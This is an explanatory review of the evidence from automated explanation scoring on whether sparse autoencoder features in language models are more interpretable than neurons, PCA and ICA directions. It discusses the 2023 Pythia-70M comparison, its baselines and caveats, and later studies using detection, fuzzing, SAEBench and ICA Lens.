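# Are sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than neurons, PCA and ICA directions? The automated-scoring evidence

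## What is being compared, and how does an explanation get a score?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one into many simple parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on language models hoping that a short phrase can describe what each part responds to, such as legal terms or words beginning with "w". Older, simpler methods also split activity into parts, and SAEs are not obviously better at it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on small open models from the Pythia family. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each part, then measured how well the explanation predicted where the part was active.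 SAE parts scored higher on average, but by less in the later layers.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a vector of numbers called its activations. Most of the 2023 comparison concerns the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, which has 512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M. A direction is a fixed line through this 512-dimensional space. Projecting the activation vector onto the line gives one number per token, and the direction is interpretable to the extent that someone can describe the text on which that number is high.

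### Why single neurons are hard to explain

Neurons are the obvious directions to start with. A neuron is one coordinate inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that transforms one token's vector at a time, and each neuron passes separately through a nonlinear function. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several things with no visible connection, a property called polysemanticity. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in an image classifier that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle common element. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues (2020), cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*,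 counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small language model. No short phrase, however well written, will predict the activity of a polysemantic neuron.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested on small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, others register faintly too. If each concept is rare, concepts seldom occur together and interference does little harm.

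Their simplest case has a network represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the data is dense, with all the concepts present together, the trained network keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When each concept is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four, arranged in two pairs, and the two concepts in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five as a pentagon. If the pentagon is regular, a concept at strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbouring direction and about −0.81 on each of the two far ones. A nonlinear function that cuts off negative and small values can remove both.

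Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although superposition would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose there are four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token, and a single neuron that either fires or stays silent. If it fires in only one situation, the model's average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and add that methods such as SAEs can find interpretable directions even where it is absent. The 2023 comparison can therefore favour SAEs without establishing why their features are easier to interpret.

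### Five ways to choose directions

The neuron basis takes each of the model's own coordinates as one direction. In the residual stream these coordinates are not strictly neurons, because no operation there acts on them one at a time. If the whole space were rotated and the weights that read from it undid the rotation, the model would behave identically with different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for places where the architecture singles the coordinates out. Random directions are the baseline, and a method that doesn't score higher than they do is no better than choosing directions at random.

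Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. But Barez and colleagues point out that a concept that matters only in certain contexts may account for little of the total variance, and that real concepts may overlap in ways that principal components cannot.

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats the activations as mixtures of statistically independent sources and tries to unmix them. *ICA Lens* (2026) describes it as a search for "statistically independent, non-Gaussian directions". ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions because a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so a direction whose activity departs strongly from that curve is more likely to carry a single source than a blend.

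PCA gives at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, and so does ICA in its classical form. For the residual stream of Pythia-70M the ceiling is 512. An SAE has no such ceiling. It takes an activation vector x and computes a list of coefficients c, then a reconstruction x̂:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one direction, scaled to length one, and Mx measures how far x extends along each row. The vector b shifts each reading. Cunningham and colleagues found that the learned shifts were always negative, so a weak reading, such as one caused by interference, falls below zero. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The transpose Mᵀ rebuilds x as a sum of the same directions, each weighted by its reading after ReLU. A feature, which some papers call a latent, is one of these hidden units together with its direction. Researchers choose the number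 of features. The main comparison used twice as many features as dimensions, or 1,024 for a 512-number stream, and Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 features for an MLP with 512 neurons.

Training adjusts M and b to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The squared error is small when the reconstruction is close to the original. The L1 norm ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so each unit of activity adds α to the loss. If a feature improves the reconstruction only a little, the loss is lower when its coefficient stays at zero. Fixing the rows at length one prevents the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening the rows to match. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality, with no clearly best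 value of α.

This loss does not measure whether the SAE's features mean anything to a person, so that has to be measured separately. The SAE is trained only on activations, 5 to 50 million of them in these experiments, with no labels or explanations.

### Scoring by simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced that measurement in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using one language model to explain the neurons of another and to grade the explanations. An explainer model receives text along with a neuron's activations and writes a short description. A simulator model then receives the description without the activations and predicts, token by token, how active the neuron will be on other text. The explanation scores higher the more closely these predictions match the neuron's actual activations. OpenAI's shorter summary, published under the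 same title, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to every kind of direction in their comparison, as follows.

1. From each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, they took a fragment of 64 tokens and recorded the direction's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
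2. They picked the 20 fragments with the highest activations and gave five of them, with the numbers, to GPT-4, which wrote an explanation.
3. They gave the explanation to GPT-3.5, which predicted the activations on five other top fragments and five random ones.
4. The correlation between predicted and real activations, over all 640 tokens, is the autointerpretability score.

They skipped any direction whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. They used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because the method needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to its possible answers, and OpenAI's public interface supplied these for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

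A correlation of 1 means that the prediction rises and falls in exact proportion to the real activity, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. In an SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 1, one feature's explanation, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", scored 0.55. Another's, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which means that the predicted activity tended to fall slightly as the real activity rose.

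Another feature, from the team's early tests, shows how the wording of an explanation affects its score. GPT-4 described the feature as "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data". One of its top fragments contains the string "for just £5.99 €6.99 $9.99", which the model splits into 14 tokens. The feature's activation is 5.51 on the pound sign, 3.73 on the euro sign, 4.88 on the dollar sign and 0 on the other 11 tokens. If a simulator were given "the dollar sign" and marked only the $, its correlation with the real activations on this string would be about 0.55. Given "currency signs", it would mark all three signs equally and reach about 0.98, short of 1 only because the three real values differ. If it were given "prices" and marked every symbol and digit of the three prices, it would get about 0.21, so in this example an explanation that is too broad scores lower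 than one that is too narrow. These simulated values are illustrative; the score the team reported for the feature, over all its fragments, was 0.38.

The score depends as much on the choice of text as on the wording. Features are inactive on most text, so ten random fragments would seldom contain a strong activation, and the score would mostly reflect noise. Top-and-random scoring, which uses the even mix of top and random fragments, avoids this problem but over-represents strong activations. Random-only scoring avoids that bias and would be the better test given enough text, but with 640 tokens it tends to underestimate how good an explanation is.

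Correlation stands in for a more demanding test. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues' gold standard was to replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's output changed. This took too much compute to run widely, but correlation tracked it reasonably well. The notes also describe an experiment in which Bills and colleagues adjusted directions in one layer to raise the score directly. The average score reached 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons, so optimising for the score can find high-scoring directions. SAE training doesn't use the score, so the score is an independent check on the features an SAE finds.

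### Detection and fuzzing

Most later studies replaced simulation with two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced both in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, a judge model receives the explanation and five short passages in shuffled order, and labels each passage 1 if it contains what the explanation describes and 0 if it doesn't. For a feature explained as American football positions, especially the tight end, a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1 and a passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* a 0. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For the same feature, marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches is not. Each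 test's score is the share of the judge's answers that are right. In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that activate the feature, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 that do not. A random explanation scores about 0.5.

Cost was one motive for the change. A simulator must make a prediction for every token, whereas a judge returns a single digit per passage. With the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Paulo and colleagues estimated $588 per 100,000 features for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation came to about $3,600 in its efficient form and $18,700 in the token-by-token form, which researchers must use when a provider withholds the probabilities. An SAE on a current model can have millions of features, so these differences affect whether researchers can afford to score them all.

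The other reason concerns text that doesn't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues say that the passages that activate a typical SAE feature make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text, and argue that an explanation should above all separate those passages from the rest. Simulation hardly tests this, because even the random fragments in the 2023 protocol had to show some variation in activity, which means that an SAE feature had to fire somewhere in each fragment. Most of the work in simulation is predicting the exact height of each activation, which matters less for a feature that is nearly always at zero.

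The tests can disagree about the same explanation. Across 800 features, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing is closer to simulation because both depend on locating the right tokens. One feature, explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise a correctly marked "is", but the explanation was too vague for it to predict which passages would contain an "is" that activated the feature.

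Detection has its own weakness. The silent passages usually come from random text, which rarely resembles what the feature responds to. The "prices" explanation that did so badly on the currency string would probably do well on detection, because few random passages mention a price. EleutherAI, the research group where most of the team worked, acknowledged this problem in a blog post on the methods. It said that the newer scores, like simulation, favour recall (the share of real activations that an explanation covers), and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision (the share of what an explanation covers that really activates the feature).

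## What did the 2023 comparison find, and was it fair to the baselines?

In the residual stream of Pythia-70M's early layers, SAE features scored clearly higher on average than the neuron basis, random directions, principal components and independent components. The lead shrank with depth. SAE features and ICA directions had similar averages in layer 4, and SAE features were barely ahead in layer 5, the last of the model's six layers. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions per method with top-and-random scoring, using SAEs trained with a sparsity weight α of 0.00086.

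Scores vary widely within a single SAE. The team listed the first five features of one at layer 1, in arbitrary order, with scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Their average is about 0.31 and their standard deviation about 0.28. If 150 features varied as much as these five, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.05 either side of their mean, so averages can separate two methods even when individual features vary this much. A good score doesn't guarantee a single meaning. The feature that scored 0.57 has an explanation in two unrelated parts, the number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns, while the one that scored 0.19 has a tidy explanation, "legal terms and court case references".

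Single scores also depend on which fragments the scorer draws. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored SAE features of Pythia-160M, a larger model in the same family, several times on different random draws from the same corpus. Under simulation scoring, the intraclass correlation between repeated scores of the same features was −0.02, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means no agreement. Average scores were steadier, ranging from 0.57 to 0.71 across four quite different corpora. The 2023 comparison used one corpus for every method, so differences between corpora do not bias it, but the ranking of the five scores above could easily change on other fragments.

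### Why the lead shrinks in later layers

Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations. SAEs may work less well in later layers, or automatic scoring may work less well there. Later features build on earlier ones and may be more complex, and they are often best described by their effect on the model's output. For example, one feature in layer 5 is active inside parentheses and raises the probability of a closing parenthesis. That effect describes the feature well, but GPT-4 received only fragments of text with activations, and those fragments might contain dates, acronyms or anything else people put in parentheses. Language models also sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token.

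Some outside evidence supports the scoring explanation. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores also fell with depth in the original study of GPT-2 neurons, which involved no SAEs. If every method scores lower in late layers, the gaps between methods will tend to narrow, even if the SAEs are just as good there. The SAEs could still be worse in late layers, though, and we can't separate the two causes from the scores alone.

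### The mix of top and random fragments

Top-and-random scoring over-represents strong activations, so an explanation can score well even if it only separates the top fragments from the random ones. To check whether this produced the SAE features' lead, the team rescored the directions on random fragments alone. Scores were much lower, but SAE features still consistently beat the baselines, especially in the early layers. The team argues that this test probably understates the lead, because SAE features are active more rarely than the baselines.

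Random fragments also test an explanation over the whole range of a direction's activity. One coordinate of the residual stream has many apostrophes among its strongest activations but very few among its middling and weak ones. An explanation that mentions only apostrophes would score well on the top fragments and badly on the rest. By contrast, one SAE feature activates mostly on apostrophes at all levels, and the weaker exceptions are mostly other punctuation.

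Top-and-random scoring can hide an SAE advantage. In the team's early tests on the layer 2 residual stream, SAE features scored no higher on average than the neuron basis. When the team scored the top and random fragments separately, SAE features beat every baseline on both.

This can happen because the score is one correlation over all the tokens together. Some coordinates of the residual stream stay high through an entire fragment, for example a passage that consists largely of numbers. GPT-4 described such directions with phrases like "numeric values, sequences, and lists". That is enough to predict high activity throughout the numerical fragments and low activity in the others. A made-up example with two fragments of four tokens shows the effect:

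| | Top fragment | Random fragment | Correlation with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted activations | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| Real activations, broad direction | 7, 9, 8, 8 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.99 |
| Real activations, sparse feature | 0, 9, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.34 |

The prediction is the same for every token in a fragment, so it explains none of the variation within fragments. This barely affects the broad direction's score, because about 97% of the variation in its activity is between the two fragments. For a sparse feature, the same prediction identifies the right fragment but not the one token that activates the feature, and the score drops to 0.34. Top-and-random scoring can therefore favour directions that follow the general subject of a passage over features that respond to particular words.

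The early tests and the paper still differ in two ways. First, SAE features lead on top-and-random scores in the early layers in the paper, including layer 2. Better training may explain some of this change, since the team had suspected that its first SAEs were poorly trained, and the features that separately trained SAEs had found in almost the same form did score higher. Second, in the early tests the neuron basis scored well above random directions in the residual stream, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found it no more interpretable than random directions. Their result is what one would expect of a space whose coordinates have no special role.

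### Thresholds

An SAE feature has a negative bias that sets weak activations to zero, which gives it an advantage unrelated to its direction. A principal component has no such threshold, so it is active for every activation vector on one side of the origin. These vectors come from a great deal of text, much of it only faintly related to what the component responds to most strongly. SAE features might score higher only because their threshold removes this noise.

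As a check, the paper limited PCA and ICA in a similar way. At each token, only a fixed number K of directions could be active, with K equal to the average number of active features in an SAE on the same layer. This accounted for at most a small fraction of the SAE lead. The limit is similar but not identical to a threshold, because whether a direction stays active depends on how active the others are at that token.

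In early tests on an MLP layer, the team removed the shift from SAE features and, separately, added one to the baselines. SAE features without the shift still scored well above neurons and random directions on top-and-random fragments. Giving random directions a proportionate negative shift, followed by a ReLU, brought no noticeable improvement. On random fragments alone, SAE features without the shift were almost useless for predicting activity, and adding a shift to the baselines perhaps raised their scores slightly. So without the shift, the directions an SAE learns are better than the baselines only when the scoring includes top fragments. On ordinary text, the features need the shift too.

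### Dictionary size

The SAEs in the main comparison had twice as many directions as PCA or ICA could produce. When there are more features, each one can be narrower, which may make it easier to describe. Cunningham and colleagues therefore scored SAEs of several sizes, all trained on 20 million activations with the same α. Features were about equally interpretable at every size, even in SAEs with fewer features than the stream has dimensions.

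An SAE with fewer features than dimensions scores just as well, so the SAE's lead does not come from having extra directions. High scores are therefore not evidence for superposition, the idea that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A larger SAE is still more useful, because it reconstructs the activations more accurately and its features together explain more of what the model is doing.

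### Neurons in the strict sense

SAE features can be compared with real neurons only in the MLP layers, and the early tests gave a clear result for one of these, layer 1. An SAE with 2,048 features, trained on that layer's 2,048 neurons, scored higher than the neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA. Neither PCA nor ICA scored higher than the neurons.

The team describes its success across all the MLP layers as "mixed". The SAEs found many features that were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead, meaning that they never became active on any text in the corpus. Outside the early layers, an SAE with twice as many features as neurons might have fewer than half of its features active enough to score. The team attributes the dead features to the nonlinear function in an MLP, which leaves a large part of the activation space unused, so a feature can get stuck pointing into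 that part during training. More features survived when the SAE used separate matrices for reading activations and for rebuilding them.

The scoring procedure skips dead features, so they do not lower the average score. The MLP averages therefore cover only the features that were still active after training. They are a fair test of whether a working SAE feature is easier to explain than a neuron, but they don't reflect that far fewer neurons than features are useless.

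### How good were the ICA and PCA baselines?

ICA was the strongest of the alternatives, despite having the least data. The SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations, and PCA used as many. ICA converged more slowly, so the team gave it about 4 million residual-stream activations and 1 million MLP activations. The team had found no working GPU version of ICA and used scikit-learn's version. *ICA Lens*, which refitted ICA with a more stable procedure in 2026, calls this baseline unoptimised and notes that standard ICA often fails to converge on the raw activations of language models.

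It is unclear how much this lowered ICA's scores. ICA can find at most one direction per dimension, which leaves little room for rare features, and more data would not change that. The team doubted that extra data would help much, but accepted that a better fit might beat its ICA baseline. This matters most in layer 4, where ICA already matched the SAE. In the early layers, a better fit would have had to close a much larger gap.

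The sampling may instead have favoured PCA, because for the early tests the team took the first components, those with the greatest variance. On the MLP layer, only the first 30 or so of the 2,048 components tended to be highly interpretable, and the later ones were not noticeably more interpretable than the neurons. The team scored between 40 and 150 directions per method, so those 30 would have made up between 20% and 75% of the PCA sample, compared with about 1.5% of all the components. Even so, PCA did not score higher than the neurons on average.

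Massive activations are another, more specific reason to expect PCA to do poorly on language models. These are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single principal component carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream in the middle layers of ten models, including Pythia-70M, which they attribute to these activations. They did not score the components for interpretability. But when a few outliers supply most of the variance, the direction of greatest variance reveals little about the rest of the text, and PCA must place every other component at right angles to it.

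The paper also compares SAE features with PCA without using explanations. The team edited the residual stream of Pythia-410M to change which name the model predicts at the end of a sentence like "Alice gave a snack to". Editing SAE features brought the model's predictions to a given distance from the target with fewer changes than editing principal components did, but the sparser SAEs ended up farther from the target because their reconstruction was imperfect.

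Pythia-410M and Pythia-70M are both very small language models. The scores come from Pythia-70M, so they alone are no reason to assume that the same ranking holds in larger models.

### Scores and heavy-tailed activations

PCA looks for high variance and ICA for distributions that are far from Gaussian. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether these properties go with a high score, using SAE features from all layers of the residual stream and SAEs from half to eight times as large as the number of dimensions. The variance of a feature's activity had almost no correlation with its score (0.02). Skew, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are, had weak positive correlations. The paper's text gives 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis, but its table gives 0.20 and 0.15.

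The team explains the result by applying the reasoning behind ICA to interference. A direction that picks up mostly interference should have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, while a real feature is inactive on most tokens and occasionally strongly active, which produces a heavy tail. The team adds that this explains why ICA did best among the alternatives. The correlations are weak support for that explanation. Even the higher figure for kurtosis, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores, and the lower one for about 2%. The correlations also compare SAE features with one another, so they do not directly show why one method does better than another.

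*ICA Lens* suggests a different reason for the link. In GPT-2 Small and two larger models, ICA directions with heavier tails tended to need less of the preceding text to become active, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. These directions often respond to a single word or short phrase, which a model can easily identify and describe from a few top fragments. When activity depends on longer context, the trigger is harder to find, and the explanation is likely to be worse even if the direction has one clear meaning. Later layers in those models contain more directions that depend on longer context, which is another reason to think that the scoring causes part of the decline in the SAE lead.

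## Has the advantage over neurons, PCA and ICA held up in later tests?

In later studies that used automated scoring, SAE features also scored higher than neurons, including on models more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M. One of these studies included principal components, which also scored lower than SAE features. The later evidence on ICA comes from human labels and other measures instead, and it suggests that the 2023 ICA baseline was weaker than it had to be.

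### Neurons

In October 2023, soon after the Pythia comparison appeared, Bricken and colleagues published a comparison of features with neurons in a one-layer model. The model had 512 neurons, and the SAE had 4,096 features. One member of the team scored features and neurons out of 14, without knowing which was which. The score depended on how confident the rater was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens that the unit made more likely to come next. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

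The rater saw text from the whole range of a unit's activity and scored each part of the range separately. Many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest activations, so this was a harder test for neurons than a list of top examples. The work was slow, and the ratings cover only 162 features and neurons. The team left out the 460 features that were never or almost never active.

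To test a larger sample, the team had Claude write explanations and then use them to predict each unit's activity on 60 snippets of nine tokens. About half of the snippets came from across the unit's range of activity. Features again scored well above neurons, but the result depended on the mix of text, as it had in the Pythia comparison. When the team reweighted the snippets to match how often such text occurs, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. A typical feature is active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so after reweighting, nearly all of the score depends on text where the feature is inactive, and even a few wrong predictions of activity lower the score sharply.

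Another test used the unit's effect on the model's output, which plays no part in SAE training. Claude read the explanation and judged, for each of 100 tokens, whether it could plausibly come next when the unit was active. Half of the tokens were ones the unit strongly promotes, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

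Paulo and colleagues compared features with neurons in much larger models, using fuzzing and detection. Since most neurons are at least slightly active on most text, the team counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32, or in a looser version the 256, most active neurons at that token. These are the median scores:

| Model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
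| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on the residual stream, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on the MLP output, 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.54 | 0.53 |

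Random explanations had a median of 0.51 on both tests, so the explanations of Llama's neurons were barely better than random ones. The stricter limit reduced the gap in fuzzing scores between the neurons and the larger SAE from 0.17 to 0.14 on Gemma, but made almost no difference on Llama. The distributions overlap. On Gemma, a quarter of the neurons under the stricter limit scored 0.70 or more on fuzzing, and a quarter of the larger SAE's features scored 0.67 or less.

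The smaller Gemma SAE is the closest match to the neurons. It has about as many features as a layer of Gemma 2 9B has neurons (14,336), and with fewer than 60 features active per token, it is about equally sparse. The SAE features still scored 0.11 higher on both tests. Location can't explain much of the gap either, because on Llama the SAE trained on the output of the MLP, where the neurons are, scored nearly as well as the one trained on the residual stream.

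### Larger SAEs score higher

In the table, the larger Gemma SAE also scores higher than the smaller one, by 0.03 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs. Automated scores generally rose as SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, whatever their design. Size made no difference in the Pythia comparison, but those SAEs had at most a few thousand features.

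Part of the rise may come from detection's reliance on random counterexamples, which matters more for the narrower features of a larger SAE. If a feature responds to one word, but only in legal documents, an explanation that omits the legal context will still score well. Paulo and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow.

Larger SAEs also did worse on some of the other tests in *SAEBench*. One of these measures absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for words beginning with "s", for example, might activate on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. Its explanation would be nearly right and would probably score well, but anyone who used the feature to find every such word would be misled. So a higher average score doesn't mean the larger SAE is better for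 every purpose.

### Recent arguments for neurons

Two studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too quickly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE features as parts of circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of units that can produce some behaviour while the other units stay fixed at their average values. The behaviour here was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". About 200 neurons reproduced it almost perfectly, and with the best method of selecting units, neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits.

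Much of this came from choosing the right neurons. Earlier circuit studies had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are no more special than those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons inside the MLP instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A "neuron" baseline can therefore look much worse than it should if it uses the wrong coordinates. Paulo and colleagues' result addresses a different question, though, because Arora and colleagues did not score explanations, and a small circuit may consist of neurons that nobody can describe.

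Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did compare interpretability, but with transcoder features instead of SAE features. A transcoder is also a sparse network, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE learns to rebuild its own input. They used a sort evaluation, which tests how well a model can tell apart the text that activates different units. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the text came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it came from the full range. This agrees with what Bricken and colleagues said about neurons that seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations.

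Many of the transcoder features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activity. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B mentioned above, a typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron. Such a copy is much like a neuron with a threshold that removes its weaker activations. This suggests that some of the advantage of learned features comes from the threshold rather than a better direction. Ye and colleagues (2025), cited by Shabalin and Piotrowski, found that neurons with a threshold can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

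That is hard to reconcile with the low scores in the table, where the neurons' activity was also limited, possibly because the limit applied to each token rather than to each neuron. If few neurons are strongly active at some token, a top-32 rule lets through weak activations, which tend not to fit a neuron's main meaning. The models and tests also differed.

Thresholds can't help when no neuron represents a concept. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best signalled it. The phrase appeared in the strongest example for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. On a broader set of classification tasks, however, neurons matched or beat the transcoders in every model tested.

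### PCA

*SAEBench* includes PCA among its baselines, and its automated test is a form of detection. For each unit, GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation and then judged 14 passages: ten random ones, two with the strongest activations and two others chosen with a preference for strong activations. SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, scored well above principal components, MLP neurons and the coordinates of the residual stream. Karvonen and colleagues fitted PCA on 200 million activations, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain its lower score.

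The lack of a threshold is a better explanation for the gap. These principal components had none, so almost every component was active to some degree at every token. This makes them poorly suited to detection, which is a yes-or-no test. *SAEBench* therefore confirms that SAEs rank above PCA but gives little evidence of how much of the gap comes from the directions themselves. The 2023 check is more informative on that point, since SAE features kept most of their lead even when PCA's activity was limited.

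*SAEBench* also compares the two methods through sparse probing, which does not use explanations. A simple classifier has to recognise a labelled concept, such as a person's profession or the programming language of a piece of code, from the activity of only a few units. SAE features did better than principal components. Their lead was smallest with a single unit, the case closest to explaining one direction at a time, and grew substantially as the number of units rose to five.

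### ICA

*ICA Lens*, the 2026 study that criticised the earlier ICA baseline, attributes much of the baseline's problems to how ICA is fitted. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts all its directions until they stop moving. The usual rule accepts a fit only if every direction has settled, so one direction that keeps oscillating is enough to reject a whole layer. On GPT-2 Small, with a million activations, this rule accepted only 2 of the 12 layers.

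Two changes greatly increased the number of accepted layers. Dividing each activation vector by its length before fitting, so that a few tokens with extremely large activations could not dominate, raised the number to 8. Requiring only 95% of the directions to settle then raised it to 10. For layers that still failed, the procedure halved the number of directions and repeated the fit.

Using more data without these changes did not consistently help. With raw activations and the strict rule, the number of accepted layers rose from 2 with 1,000 activations to 7 with 100,000, then fell back to 2 with a million. ICA had less data than the other methods in the Pythia comparison, but these figures suggest that the shape of the data may have been the bigger problem. However, they come from another model, and directions from a converged fit aren't necessarily easier to explain.

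To find out whether the directions meant anything, annotators labelled a random sample of 150 that had settled, 50 each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. For each direction, they read the text that activated it most strongly, proposed a label and tested it on sentences of their own. They had high confidence in 127 of the labels and less in 15, and could not find a clear label for the remaining 8 directions.

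One direction in GPT-2 Small is labeled "gaming language". Its activity reached 21.5 in a sentence beginning "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up", but only 0.2 in a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner. A second expert wrote new test sentences of this kind for each of the 127 high-confidence labels and judged that 121 labels held up and the other 6 held up in part.

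This is good evidence that most ICA directions have a meaning that a person can find, but we can't use it to compare them with SAE features, because nobody labelled SAE features by the same procedure and the study did no automated scoring. The annotators could also learn far more about each direction than GPT-4 could in 2023, when it saw five fragments and could not test its guesses. An expert with the same tools might well find clear labels for as many SAE features, or more. Bricken and colleagues' ratings don't provide the missing comparison, because they used a different scale on a different model and gave much more weight to weak activations.

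Sparse probing does allow a direct comparison. In all three models, a classifier that used a few ICA directions was about as accurate as one that used the same number of features from public SAEs, and more accurate than one that used principal components. ICA's lead over PCA matches the 2023 ranking, in which ICA was the best of the alternatives. It also supports the idea that unusual distributions are a better guide to useful directions than high variance. But probing tests whether a direction carries information about a concept chosen in advance. A direction can carry that information and still respond to several other things, which would lower its score for a written explanation.

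*ICA Lens* also measured how much context each direction needs, and on that basis suggests that heavy-tailed directions are easier to explain because they need less. It cut the text before a strongly activating token down to the last token, then the last two, and so on up to eleven, and recorded how much text a direction needed to rank among the 15 strongest again. A direction for the word "after" needed only the word itself, while one for repeated section headings needed nearly eight tokens on average.

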